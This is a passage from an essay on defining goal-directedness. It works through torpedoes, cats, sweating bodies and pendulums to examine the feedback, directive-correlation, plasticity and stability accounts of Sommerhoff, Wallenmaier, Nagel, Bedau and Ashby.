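With no ship in range the error is zero, as it is when the torpedo is heading straight for one. The reference value exists, but the input already matches it, so an engineer who looked only at the error would conclude that nothing was wrong. She could distinguish the last three rows by pushing the torpedo slightly off course. It would turn back towards a ship in front, swing round towards a ship behind, and keep its new heading if no ship were in range.

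Suppose the torpedo has a second loop that compares the total loudness, *L* + *R*, with a reference value of 10 and makes the torpedo circle while the total is lower. In an empty sea the total is 0 and the error is 10, so the torpedo circles. We can now reasonably say that it is searching for something absent, and anyone who opened the casing could find the reference value. An internal reference value can therefore solve the problem of the missing object, as long as it is set for a quantity that the object would change.

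The solution creates a problem for a definition based on feedback. If a ship is directly behind the torpedo, the total is 4, and it rises as the torpedo circles and picks up the ship's sound better. In an empty sea, the total stays at 0 whatever the torpedo does. The torpedo still has a reference value and an error, but its output has no effect on its input, so there is no loop. To call the circling feedback behaviour, one has to say what would happen if a ship were there.

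### One behaviour, several goals

Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. In an example Tugby takes from the 1963 book, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouching fits both trying to catch a mouse and trying to catch a bird. One could reply that the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared. Scheffler answered that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the same test makes cream a goal of its crouching.

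A partial reply to this answer is to ask what the crouching depends on now. The cat would stay where it was if someone removed all the cream from the house, but would presumably give up sooner or later if someone blocked the hole. Its response to a bowl of cream shows only what it would do next. But even with the improved test, we cannot tell whether the cat is waiting for a mouse, a vole or just something to eat.

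Defining a goal by what would happen raises problems that Tugby compares with those philosophers have had in defining words like "fragile". Suppose a cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest and catch nothing, even though its goal now is to catch a mouse. Requiring the cat to keep its present state of mind for long enough would deal with the salmon, but not with outside interference, such as prey whose odd shadows confuse a hunting bird. And if the definition excludes everything that might prevent the catch, it amounts only to the claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and any goal.

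Tugby sees this as a reason to take seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems, which explains what they would do but can't be reduced to it. The idea may be right, but it does not help an observer choose between the mouse and the vole. The problem matters less to an engineer testing torpedoes, because she can choose the test conditions and does not need a definition that also covers animals such as salmon.

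The torpedo circling in an empty sea raises the same problem as the cat, because it would chase a warship, a fishing boat or a noise-maker towed on a cable. A test like blocking the cat's hole can't show which of these is its goal, since its circling doesn't depend on any particular object. The torpedo's reference values do narrow the possible goals. They exclude the rock on the seabed, because the torpedo has no setting for rocks, and they set its target as equal loudness on both sides and a total of 10. If its goal is a set of microphone readings, it has one goal and an engineer can find it.

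A torpedo that steers by sound can get the same readings from a ship and a noise-maker. Sailors would say that the noise-maker fooled the torpedo, which assumes that the ship was its real goal, but no setting inside the torpedo refers to ships. Some philosophers have held that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally, whether or not it reaches that goal. Tugby doubts that simple systems can literally represent anything. Even if a setting of 10 does represent something, it represents a loudness rather than a ship.

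It is also hard to tell which goal a machine has when it fails systematically. The philosopher Douglas Ehring imagined a bird of prey that always misses slightly and wounds its victims, so it behaves just as if it wanted to wound them. Similarly, suppose one weak microphone makes a torpedo always pass a few metres behind the ship. Its behaviour suggests that it is aiming at the water there. Its readings match their reference values all the way, so nothing has gone wrong in the loop. To call the microphone faulty, an engineer has to know what the torpedo is for, and she learns that from the people who ordered it. Taylor's charge about human purposes therefore still holds on this point.

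Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They examine attempts to find the goals of complex agents from their behaviour and from the internal states of models. They see technical and conceptual problems in both approaches, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This conclusion seems too strong for a torpedo. After enough trials, two engineers who had never heard of a navy could agree that it steers by sound and at what loudness it stops circling, though they would have no way to agree that it was pursuing ships.

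## Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Whether a snake's strike at a frog uses feedback depends on what the snake would do if the frog moved, and whether a cat is waiting for a mouse depends on what the cat would do if someone blocked the mouse's hole. The 1943 definition of a goal did not compare what happens with what would happen in other circumstances. Sommerhoff (1950) made such a comparison central to his own definition in *Analytical biology*, published in the same year as Taylor's attack.

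Sommerhoff used "adaptation" broadly for the forms of purposiveness found in nature, and thought they all involved an appropriate response. Whether a response is appropriate depends on the circumstances. For example, sweating helps in a heatwave but does harm in a snowstorm. He therefore defined directive correlation as a relation between a response, its circumstances and a later outcome.

### The definition

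Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, quotes the definition in full. It connects four events at three times:

- At time *t*0, the coenetic variable (from the Greek for "common") has some value *c*.
- At a later time *t*1, the surroundings are in a state *E*, the circumstances.
- Also at *t*1, the system does something, *R*, the response.
- At *t*2, an outcome *G* may follow, the focal condition.

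Both *E* and *R* depend on *c*, so we can write them as *e*(*c*) and *r*(*c*). The response is directively correlated with the circumstances, over some set of possible values of *c*, if two clauses hold:

(a) Any change of *c* within the set changes both *e*(*c*) and *r*(*c*).

(b) Every matching pair, *e*(*c*) with *r*(*c*), brings about *G*, and no mismatched pair does.

One of Sommerhoff's examples is an anti-aircraft gun. The coenetic variable is the plane's flight when the gun's instruments detect it. This determines where the plane is and how fast it is going when the gun fires, and through the instruments it also determines where the gun points. The focal condition is a hit. If the shell takes 10 seconds to arrive, the gun must aim 1,000 metres ahead of a plane flying at 100 metres per second and 1,500 metres ahead of one flying at 150. Either aim would miss the other plane. (Wallenmaier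 seems to treat the gun's own position as the circumstances, but the plane's flight does not change that position, so clause (a) would fail.)

### A body in three kinds of weather

Wallenmaier also applies the definition to sweating, which keeps the body's internal temperature normal when the weather warms up. In a simplified version, cool, mild or hot weather adds a heat load *E* of −1, 0 or +1 to the body. The body's extra heat loss *R* can also be −1, 0 or +1. The table gives the body's departure from normal temperature, *E* − *R*, for all nine pairs.

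| Weather | *R* = −1 (saves heat) | *R* = 0 | *R* = +1 (sweats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, *E* = −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Mild, *E* = 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hot, *E* = +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

A healthy body saves heat in cool weather, does nothing in mild weather and sweats in hot weather. Any change in the weather changes both *E* and *R*, as clause (a) requires. The three matching pairs, on the diagonal, give a normal temperature and the other six do not, as clause (b) requires.

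Suppose that a man's body does not respond to the weather, but on a hot day he happens to eat a spicy lunch that makes him sweat. His temperature stays normal, and an observer would think his response appropriate. If the day had been cool, the same lunch would have left him 2 units too cold. Changing the weather changes *E* but not *R*, so clause (a) fails. Even if he chose spicy food by chance on every hot day of the summer, the perfect statistical correlation would not be a directive correlation. It would be one if the heat made him choose the food.

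A body that always has *R* = 0 fails clause (a) too, although it could keep a normal temperature for years on an island where the weather is always mild. An animal inside a perfectly insulating shell also fails, because the weather never changes *E*. The part of clause (b) about mismatched pairs excludes outcomes that are too easy to achieve. If *G* were "within 2 units of normal", all nine pairs would achieve it, so matching the response to the weather would be pointless.

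### Purpose without feedback

The definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would have happened under other conditions as well as on what did happen. It therefore handles two cases that were problems for the 1943 scheme. A torpedo that runs out of fuel and sinks onto a rock would have sunk along the same path if the rock had been elsewhere, so its path is not directively correlated with the rock's position. A good clock stays in step with the sun, but it would run at the same rate if the earth turned more slowly, so it is not directively correlated with the sun either. Some definitions of optimisation in AI alignment research later took a similar form.

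Directive correlation also does not require feedback. When a snake strikes at a frog, the frog's position at *t*0 determines both where the frog is at *t*1 and where the snake aims. That is enough for directive correlation, even if the snake cannot correct the strike on its way.

When someone sets a machine to run into a lamp, the directive correlation holds only for the person and the machine together. It would disappear if the person left and someone else moved the lamp.

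Feedforward fits the definition particularly well. In the house with an outdoor thermometer, the outdoor temperature determines both how much heat the house needs and how much fuel the heater burns, and a well-designed schedule matches the two exactly. The heater responds only to what the thermometer can detect, so the heating is directively correlated with the weather but not with an oven indoors.

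Feedback provides another route from the coenetic variable to the response. Wallenmaier describes an incubator with a capsule that swells as the inside warms, reducing the flow of fuel. Hot weather changes the fuel supply only after it has warmed the incubator slightly, so the match is not exact. In the weather example, a proportional loop with a gain of 9 would respond to a heat load of +1 with a heat loss of 0.9, leaving the body 0.1 units too warm.

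If *G* means exactly normal temperature, this loop fails clause (b). Widening *G* to include anything within 0.2 units of normal works for the three kinds of weather, since every mismatched pair still misses by at least 0.9. But it doesn't work if we divide the weather more finely and include days with a heat load of 0.1. A body that did nothing on such a day, as if the load were 0, would be only 0.1 units too warm. That mismatched pair achieves *G*, so clause (b) fails, although the body has not changed. Whether the relation holds should not depend on how finely we divide the weather. The definition would be better if it required only pairs mismatched by more than the tolerance to miss *G*.

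### Learning and evolution

The interval between *t*0 and *t*1 can be of any length, which let Sommerhoff apply the same relation to learning and evolution. The interval is minutes for sweating but may be months for learning. Suppose a farmer builds a henhouse north of the barn in spring, and by autumn a fox has learned to go there. The farmer's decision is the coenetic variable because it determines both where the hens are in autumn and, through the fox's experience, which way the fox goes. If the farmer had built to the south, the fox would have learned to go south.

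In evolution the interval covers many generations. The climate in which a hare's ancestors lived has determined the hare's winter coat through natural selection and, as long as that climate lasts, also determines the winters the hare faces now. In a milder climate, both the coat and the winters would have been different. The coat cannot change overnight to suit the weather, but over thousands of years selection matches it to the climate. Because this matching happens over generations, the relation belongs to the line of descent rather than to any individual hare.

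The longer interval also makes the match more likely to fail. If the henhouse burns down or the snow stops coming, the old coenetic variable no longer determines the present circumstances. The fox then visits an empty field, or the hare stays white on brown ground. Taylor would have had to say that the fox still desires hens and falsely believes they are there. Sommerhoff's relation does not hold that night, although it may hold over the whole season if the fox eventually learns to go elsewhere.

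### Ashby's version

Ashby (1951) copied extracts from Sommerhoff's book into *Volume 15 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which continues into 1952, and indexed Sommerhoff's remarks on memory and serial adaptation. He also recorded Sommerhoff's statement of the basic problem of theoretical biology, which is how "myriads of blind, stupid, and by inclination chaotic, atoms" can obey physics and chemistry and still form organisms that seem to act with a purpose.

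Ashby returned to the idea several times in his journals between 1958 and 1963. Under the index heading *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, he listed notes that put the relation into set theory (1958), a matrix (1960) and algebra (1961). Another 1961 note was about getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation, and a 1963 note connected the relation with the correction of noise.

In a paper of 1970, Conant and Ashby called Sommerhoff's approach perhaps the most general account of regulation. They presented it as five variables, beginning with the set *Z* of all events that may occur and the subset *G* of good ones. At an airport, *Z* contains everything that could happen there, good and bad, and *G* contains what effective regulation ensures. The other three variables in Sommerhoff's scheme are the coenetic variable, the circumstances and the response. If *z*(*E*, *R*) is the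 event that a pair of circumstances and response produces, then regulation succeeds when

*z*(*e*(*c*), *r*(*c*)) is in *G* for every *c*

For the body, *Z* contains the five possible temperatures from −2 to +2, and *G* contains only 0. Treating *G* as a set makes tolerance easy to include, because *G* can contain a band of temperatures and this condition does not involve mismatched pairs. However, the body with a fixed response on the mild island and the animal in the insulating shell also satisfy this condition, so clause (a) is still needed to exclude them.

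The notation also makes it possible to count responses. A body that can only sweat or do nothing has two responses, so it cannot cope with three kinds of weather that each need a different one. Ashby generalised this limit in his law of requisite variety.

### Degrees of directive correlation

Wallenmaier objected on two grounds to Sommerhoff's definition and to the account of goal-directed systems that Ernest Nagel based on it in 1961. His first objection was that the relation is deterministic. In a living body, many signals travel as hormones in the blood and will probably reach their targets, but may not. A definition in which the matched response always produces *G* describes only systems with an efficiency of 100 per cent. His second objection was that the relation is all-or-none, so it treats a system that copes with two values of a disturbance the same as one that copes with 25.

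The second complaint is unfair to Sommerhoff, who held that directive correlation has a degree, which is greater when it covers a wider range of variation. His definition allows for this, since clause (a) concerns changes of the coenetic variable within a set, and a larger set means a higher degree. In the table, a body that sweats in hot weather but cannot save heat has *R* = 0 on cool and mild days and *R* = +1 on hot ones. It meets both clauses for mild and hot weather, but fails them once we include cool weather. The healthy body meets them for all three. Sommerhoff can therefore rank the healthy body above this one, and a system that copes with 25 values above one that copes with only two of them.

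Wallenmaier is right that Sommerhoff's degree of directive correlation doesn't measure reliability. If a body's sweat glands fail on one hot day in a hundred, the degree cannot reflect the fact that they usually work. Range is also an awkward measure when there are several disturbances, because one animal may tolerate more heat and another more wind, so that neither range includes the other.

As an alternative, Wallenmaier proposed a measure in bits. A disturbance with *q* equally likely values has a variety of log2 *q* bits, so eight equally likely temperatures have 3 bits. He wrote *T* for the amount of variety that gets from one place to another. The places are the disturbance *D*, the controller *C* and the "pool" *P*, which is whatever the system keeps steady. The efficiency of regulation is the share of the variety that the controller prevents from reaching the pool:

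efficiency = 1 − *T*(*D*;*C*;*P*)/*T*(*D*;*P*)

Here *T*(*D*;*P*) is the variety that would reach the pool without a controller, and *T*(*D*;*C*;*P*) is what reaches it when the controller is working. The amount of self-regulation, *S*, is the efficiency multiplied by the variety that reaches the controller:

*S* = efficiency × *T*(*D*;*C*)

If the three kinds of weather are equally likely, their variety is log2 3, or 1.58 bits, and the measure gives these results:

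| Body | Variety reaching the controller | Variety reaching the temperature | Efficiency | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| Cannot save heat | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits | 42% | 0.39 bits |
| Never responds | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

The second factor in *S* excludes insulation. A perfect thermos flask keeps all outside variety away from its contents, so it is 100 per cent efficient compared with a flask without a vacuum. But no variety reaches a controller either, so *S* is 0. Clause (a) excludes the insulating shell for a similar reason.

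Wallenmaier's example of imperfect regulation contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect his formulas. Eight temperatures with unequal probabilities have a variety of 2.7 bits, and he calculated that 0.7 bits get past the controller, for an efficiency of 74 per cent. But by his figures the pool ends up in one of two equally likely states, and the disturbance fully determines which, so 1 bit gets past the controller and the efficiency is about 63 per cent.

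A more serious difficulty is that *S* depends on where the body lives. Wallenmaier estimated, from the range of temperatures alone, that the weather has 6.84 bits of variety in Michigan and 5.49 in Puerto Rico. Someone whose body coped perfectly with both would gain more than one bit of self-regulation by moving from Puerto Rico to Michigan. He accepted this, and described self-regulation as relative to the disturbance. *S* is a sensible measure of how much a body regulates itself in a given climate, but Sommerhoff's range is a better guide to what the body can do, because it includes weather that the body could handle but has never experienced.

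### Choosing the focal condition

Wallenmaier remarks that neither Sommerhoff nor Nagel restricts what may count as *G*. Even a dangerous condition can therefore qualify. For example, a body with its controls reversed would sweat in cool weather and save heat in hot weather, leaving it 2 units too cold on cool days and 2 units too warm on hot days. Suppose *G* is "2 units away from normal" and these are the only two kinds of weather. A change in the weather changes both *E* and *R*. The two pairs that this body produces both achieve *G*, while the two mismatched pairs, which give a normal temperature, do not. Both clauses hold, so the body's responses are directively correlated with the weather, with a dangerous temperature as the focal condition.

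If we required *G* to be good for the organism, we would also have to define what is good for it, and the requirement could not apply to the anti-aircraft gun, which has no welfare. Ashby noted in 1961 that people often forget that planning must have a goal, and he indexed the page under directive correlation as "need for goal".

Wallenmaier's measure still requires the choice. A pool scores well for staying constant, whatever its value, so a body that stayed at a fatal 20 °C in all weathers would score as well as one that stayed at 37 °C. The analyst also has to decide what the pool is. Wallenmaier discusses the industrial reaction that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. When more nitrogen is added, the reaction produces more ammonia until a certain ratio of the concentrations returns to its old value. The analyst will find regulation if the pool is this ratio, but not if it is the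 amount of ammonia, which changes with every addition.

Sommerhoff's relation narrows the choice. Once an analyst has picked a *G* and a coenetic variable, whether the two clauses hold is a fact about the physical system. Calling the rock a torpedo's goal does not make the torpedo's course depend on the rock's position. But the relation is not always enough to choose between two candidates. In trials with ships alone, a torpedo that steers by sound meets both clauses whether *G* is "hits the ship" or "hits the source of the noise". Once the trials include a noise-maker, only the second *G* meets both clauses, but a navy would still choose the first.

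## Braithwaite's and Nagel's tests for goal-directed systems

To apply Sommerhoff's definition, an observer has to find a common cause behind a response and its circumstances. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the British philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a simpler test, by which behaviour is goal-directed if it would reach the same end under a range of conditions. He called this property plasticity. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel added requirements in *The Structure of Science* (1961), partly to exclude cases such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

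### Plasticity and persistence

Braithwaite treated behaviour as a chain of causes. Where the chain ends depends on the system's initial state and on the field conditions, which are the relevant facts about its surroundings while the chain runs. He used "variancy" to mean all the sets of field conditions under which the chain ends in the goal, and counted behaviour as plastic if there is more than one such set. Suppose a ship may hold its course, turn left or turn right. A torpedo that steers by sound hits it in all three cases, while a shell hits it only in the case the gunner expected.

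Nagel paired plasticity with persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances along the way. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a torpedo that follows the noise of a passing pod of whales and turns back towards its target ship once the whales have gone.

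A river and a ball in a bowl are also plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say that they have goals. Rain can fall anywhere in the river's basin and still reach the sea, and if a landslide blocks the valley, the water rises until it flows over or round the debris. The ball comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and returns there after a push. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel admitted that the two properties occur in "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium. Rosenblueth and colleagues could have excluded the river and the ball as passive, since gravity supplies their energy, but the same rule also excluded soaring birds.

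Plasticity is an even weaker test without persistence. Lee and McShea point out that something wandering at random along a line or over a flat surface will eventually reach any given point if no barrier stops it. A drunk in an endless car park would therefore find his car from any starting point, even with no tendency to walk towards it.

Braithwaite's test also excludes too much. A patient with purpose tremor may never manage to bring a glass to his mouth. If no field conditions would let him succeed, the variancy is empty and, by the test, his movement has no goal. Tugby quotes a later critic, Lowell Nissen, who called such accounts theories of "trial and success".

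### Nagel's system

Nagel described his discussion as "heavily indebted" to Sommerhoff, in a footnote that Wallenmaier quotes. It concerns a system *S*, its surroundings *E* and a state *G* that *S* can be in. The variables *A*, *B* and *C* describe the parts of *S* that affect whether it is in *G*. In a small example adapted from Wallenmaier, each variable can be 1, 2 or 3, and *S* is in *G* when all three are equal:

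- At first the values are (1, 1, 1), so *S* is in *G*.
- Then *A* changes to 3. This is a primary variation, a change that would take *S* out of *G* if the other variables stayed the same.
- *B* and *C* also change to 3. The values are now (3, 3, 3), and *S* is in *G* again.

Nagel called *S* "directively organized" with respect to *A* if the other parts compensate in this way for every value of *A* within some range. Each value of *A* in the range has exactly one matching pair of values for *B* and *C*. The range must contain more than one value, and a wider range means a higher degree of directive organisation. The primary variation can also come from outside *S*, in which case a variable for the surroundings replaces *A*.

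Nagel's favourite biological case was the water content of blood, which stays near 90 per cent. If someone drinks a lot, the kidneys remove more water from the blood and the muscles release less into it. Nagel used systems like this to explain what biologists mean by a function. As Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024), a part has a function for Nagel if it contributes to the system's *G*, so claims about functions become claims about ordinary causes.

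### The independence condition

A steady wind pushes a pendulum sideways until gravity pulls it back just as hard, and there it comes to rest. For each strength of wind, exactly one restoring force balances it, and the pendulum always settles where gravity supplies that force. If *G* is "at rest" and a change in the wind is the primary variation, the pendulum seems to be directively organised.

Nagel excluded it with a condition that he took from Sommerhoff. Within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He called such variables "orthogonal". In a pendulum, a bob of mass *m* on a string of length *L*, displaced by a small distance *x*, experiences a force of

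*F* = −(*mg*/*L*)*x*

where *g* is the strength of gravity and the minus sign means that the force points back towards the middle. With a 1 kg bob and a 1 m string, a displacement of 5 cm gives a force of about 0.49 newtons. Nobody can hold the bob at 5 cm and choose another value for gravity's pull back.

In a heated room, by contrast, someone could override the thermostat and turn the furnace off when the room is at 10 °C, or run it at full power at 17 °C. The table compares the two systems, using the earlier heater with its dial at 20 °C and a gain of 9. The heater's output is again given in degrees of eventual warming.

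| System | First variable | Possible values of the second at that moment | Its value in the working system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Displacement 5 cm | Only 0.49 N | 0.49 N |
| Pendulum | Displacement 10 cm | Only 0.98 N | 0.98 N |
| Heated room | Temperature 10 °C | Anything from off to full power | 90 degrees |
| Heated room | Temperature 17 °C | Anything from off to full power | 27 degrees |

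The condition applies only to values at one moment. Over time, the furnace has to depend on the temperature, or it could not compensate for anything.

### Woodfield's objection and the Watt governor

But while the thermostat is working, the temperature determines the heater's output as strictly as the displacement determines the force on the bob. The pendulum's equation has the same form as the controller's, *o* = *K*(*r* − *p*), with a reference value of 0 and a gain of *mg*/*L*. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised Nagel's condition in 1976. As Bedau explains the difficulty, the condition excludes most of the systems it should admit. In any goal-directed system that works properly, the restoring forces match the disturbances, so the two are not independent.

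Nagel answered in 1977 that the condition should disregard any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread further apart as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. The arms' spread varies with the engine's speed only because the governor is connected to the engine. When it is disconnected, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because no known law of nature connects the two.

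Bedau replied that we can treat the marble the same way. If someone shatters the bowl, nothing pushes a displaced marble back, so the balance of forces in the bowl also depends on how its parts are arranged. This objection works against Nagel's wording, but the cases differ because unhitching the governor leaves both the arms and the engine free to take any value, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. Nagel could have required that someone be able to cut the connection and still vary both sides of it.

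The marble can still meet the condition if a flexible sheet replaces the bowl, so that an experimenter can tilt the surface under the marble as she likes. She can then set the slope and the marble's position separately, and the forces on the marble balance as they do in a bowl only when she shapes the sheet like one. So the marble meets the condition if we treat the shape of the surface as a variable, but not if we treat it as part of the background.

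Delay is not enough to defend Nagel's test, because some passive things also respond late. A radiator may still be hot from a few minutes ago, when the room was colder, so the heating may not match the current temperature even while the thermostat is working, whereas the pull on a pendulum bob never lags behind its displacement. But memory foam, which nobody thinks has the goal of being flat, also has a delayed response. The force with which it pushes back depends on both how deep the dent is and how long someone has been pressing it.

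### Which variables have to be independent?

Nagel suggested that independence was a routine requirement that only prevents an observer from describing the same fact twice. Bedau objects that it isn't clear which variables Nagel meant, and considers several possibilities.

If the test requires only two independent variables of any kind, a slightly more complicated pendulum passes it. Bedau imagines one that hangs from a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, and another that hangs from a balloon, where gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Most real pendulums have some such complication. Bedau accepts that this version of the test at least excludes a simple pendulum, but that seems too generous. A physicist would normally describe a simple pendulum by its position and velocity, which are independent because the bob can pass any point at any speed.

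The heated room, by contrast, fails the condition if we list the rate at which heat escapes through the walls alongside the indoor and outdoor temperatures, because the two temperatures determine the heat loss by physical law. We can drop the heat loss as redundant, but then we could also drop the force on the pendulum, which its position already determines. Removing redundant variables makes any description satisfy the condition, so the condition cannot distinguish the room from the pendulum.

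Requiring two independent restoring forces, like those of the kidneys and the muscles that regulate water in the blood, would not exclude every pendulum. Bedau describes one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. The requirement would also wrongly exclude a torpedo that steers with a single rudder. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

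Robert Van Gulick suggested that the connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by adding complications to his pendulum that still don't give it a goal. An electromagnet runs off a distant waterfall, and the length of a rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau seems right that complexity alone is not enough, but his example shows less about useful kinds of complexity, because neither the waterfall nor the traffic responds to the bob's position.

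### Feedback, degrees and value

Requiring negative feedback may be a better way to exclude the pendulum. In *Teleology*, Tugby sees this requirement as complementary to Nagel's condition, since he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent under the laws of nature. A governor and a pendulum also differ measurably in what supplies the energy for the correction. A governor's arms take a little energy from the engine and control a much larger flow of steam, whereas a push on a pendulum itself supplies the energy that brings the bob back. Requiring a deviation to control a separate supply of energy would exclude all of Bedau's pendulums, the river and the ball, but it would still admit some natural processes. If a warm sea produced clouds that shaded it from the sun, for example, its temperature would control a large energy supply.

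Tugby also wonders why we shouldn't accept that the ball is goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile. Nagel already allowed for degrees, and Tugby suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have agreed, since in 1950 they seemed willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. The philosopher Samir Okasha gives this approach some support in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). He notes that Nagel took for granted that he knew which things were goal-directed, and he doubts that they form a natural kind. If they don't, our reluctance to include the ball is weak evidence against a definition that includes it.

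The obvious measures of how goal-directed a system is rank a marble in a bowl too high. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more often something moves towards its goal than it would by chance, and plasticity by how much longer its route is than a straight line. They applied these measures to bacteria swimming towards an attractive chemical and to a person following a heat gradient. A marble in a bowl of thick oil would roll straight to the bottom from any side and get a perfect score on both, ahead of a bacterium that wanders on its way to food. Lee and McShea avoid this result by using their measures only to compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

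Bedau concludes that these tests leave out value. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves as it would in an ordinary bowl, but its settling at the bottom is now good for the animal, so it is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for goal-directedness, and he allows the condition to be met when someone merely believed or intended that the system would be of value.

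Bedau's account also means that we can't tell from how a system works whether it is goal-directed. Suppose an engine and governor had come together by chance on a lifeless planet. They would hold their speed as well as Watt's did, but Bedau would have to deny that they had a goal, because nobody benefits from them or intended to benefit. Nagel could have applied his test to that engine without considering who benefited from it.

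## Ashby's account of purpose as stability

Bedau thought an account of goals must mention what is good for something. Ashby gave survival a similar place but tried to define it by measurement. In his 1940 paper "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium" he proposed that an animal's adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a system in stable equilibrium. *Dynamics of the Cerebral Cortex* (1947) applied this idea to the brain and treated the cortex as a purely physical system. Ashby argued that if the cortex can reorganise itself in many ways, its reorganisations must automatically produce more and more states of equilibrium. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) he asked whether a strictly determinate machine can reorganise itself at all, which many people had denied. His answer led to the homeostat, a machine that searches at random for a stable arrangement.

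Ashby set out the whole theory in *Design for a Brain* (1952). In it, an animal acts as it does because its physical and chemical state at that moment permits nothing else, never because the action will be useful later. Ashby thought that appealing to later usefulness would be circular, since he wanted to explain where apparently purposeful behaviour comes from. His standard problem was how a kitten comes to behave suitably near a fire. At first it may spit at the fire, stalk it or walk almost into it. The grown cat sits where the warmth is moderate, moves closer when the fire burns low and jumps away from a falling coal.

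### States, fields and regions

Ashby defines a variable as any quantity that a pointer on a dial could show, and a system as a list of variables that an experimenter has chosen from the endless number in any real machine. The system's state is the set of their values at one moment. The experimenter starts the system in some state and records the states that follow, which together form a line of behaviour. The field is the pattern of all such lines, from every possible starting state. In one of Ashby's examples, experimenters bled dogs severely, put them on a standard diet and measured their weight and haemoglobin every week. On a graph of weight against haemoglobin, each recovery is a line, and the lines from four starting points give a sample of the field.

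A system is state-determined if its present state fixes what happens next, regardless of how the system reached that state. Ashby called such systems "absolute" in 1952. Suppose two dials read 0 and 2.0 on two occasions. A tenth of a second later, they read 0.2 and 2.1 the first time but 0.1 and 1.8 the second. This system isn't state-determined, so the experimenter has probably left out a relevant variable. A pendulum's angle alone is not state-determined, because the bob passes each point in both directions, but its angle and velocity together are.

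Ashby assumed that experimenters can always find a state-determined system that includes the variables they care about. The present state of such a system determines what it does next, so a future goal isn't needed to explain it. If a cat sometimes crosses the kitchen to its bowl and sometimes stays on its chair, the experimenter looks for another present variable, such as the cat's blood glucose.

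Only one line leaves each point in the field of a state-determined system, so the lines never cross and are easy to follow. The experimenter marks out a region of the field. A line is stable for that region if it starts inside and never leaves, and the region is stable if every line that starts there stays inside. Suppose a thermostat is set to 37 °C and someone warms the bath to 40 °C. If the temperature then stays between 36 and 40 °C, the line is stable for that range. If one part of the thermostat were connected backwards, the temperature would keep moving away from 37 °C, and Ashby joked that we would have to consider the melting point of the solder to set any limit to it.

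Stability in this sense is a property of the field, not the object. A ball on a corrugated sheet may be rolling away from a ridge and towards a trough, so it makes no sense to ask whether the ball itself is stable. A square card balanced on one edge is unstable if pushed on its face but, in theory, stable if pushed along the edge.

### Essential variables

For an animal, survival determines which region matters. Ashby remarked that a live horse and a dead one sell for quite different prices, although the matter and energy are still there after death, so he needed another way to describe the difference. He proposed that every species has essential variables, closely linked quantities that must stay within certain limits for the animal to live. For example, cutting a man's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect his survival, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from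 120 millimetres of mercury to 30.

An experimenter can find the essential variables by making a large change in each variable and watching what follows. Some changes soon disappear, while others grow and spread to more variables until the animal has become something very different. This method ranks the variables only roughly by importance, but Ashby thought this was enough.

Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. Blood glucose, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls too low, adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, and the animal becomes hungry and eats. When it rises too high, insulin makes the liver take glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the excess. Ashby saw no sharp line between such reactions and behaviour in the wider world. A thirsty fish only has to swallow and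 a thirsty antelope has to find a river and a way down to it, but both keep the water in their blood within limits. He also went through a motor car part by part, arguing that its brakes limit the stress on the passengers' bones.

Human purposes fit the definition less well. Ashby asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes, and replied only that he was dealing mainly with simpler creatures. He also set aside behaviour that preserves the species rather than the individual. This excludes a bird gathering twigs for eggs it has not yet laid, since the work does little to keep the bird's own temperature or blood glucose stable. This is a large omission because nest-building is one of the things that made people want to explain behaviour by its ends.

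### Goal-seeking as a kind of stability

When something displaces a stable system from its resting state, the system moves in a way that matches the displacement and returns it to that state. Ashby was willing to call this goal-seeking. He accepted that a pendulum seeks the centre, as a medieval scientist would have said, although Nagel later took care to exclude the pendulum. Adaptive behaviour is narrower than goal-seeking, because the states the system returns to must be ones in which the organism stays alive.

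Ashby argued that some apparent intelligence is only the shape of a field. Suppose something in a machine blocks the direct route to rest, so one variable has to go past its resting value and stay there while a second variable changes. An observer who thought the machine was alive might admire its foresight. Ashby considered it equally reasonable to say that the machine was blindly obeying the laws of its nature and that it showed a rudimentary skill in getting round obstacles.

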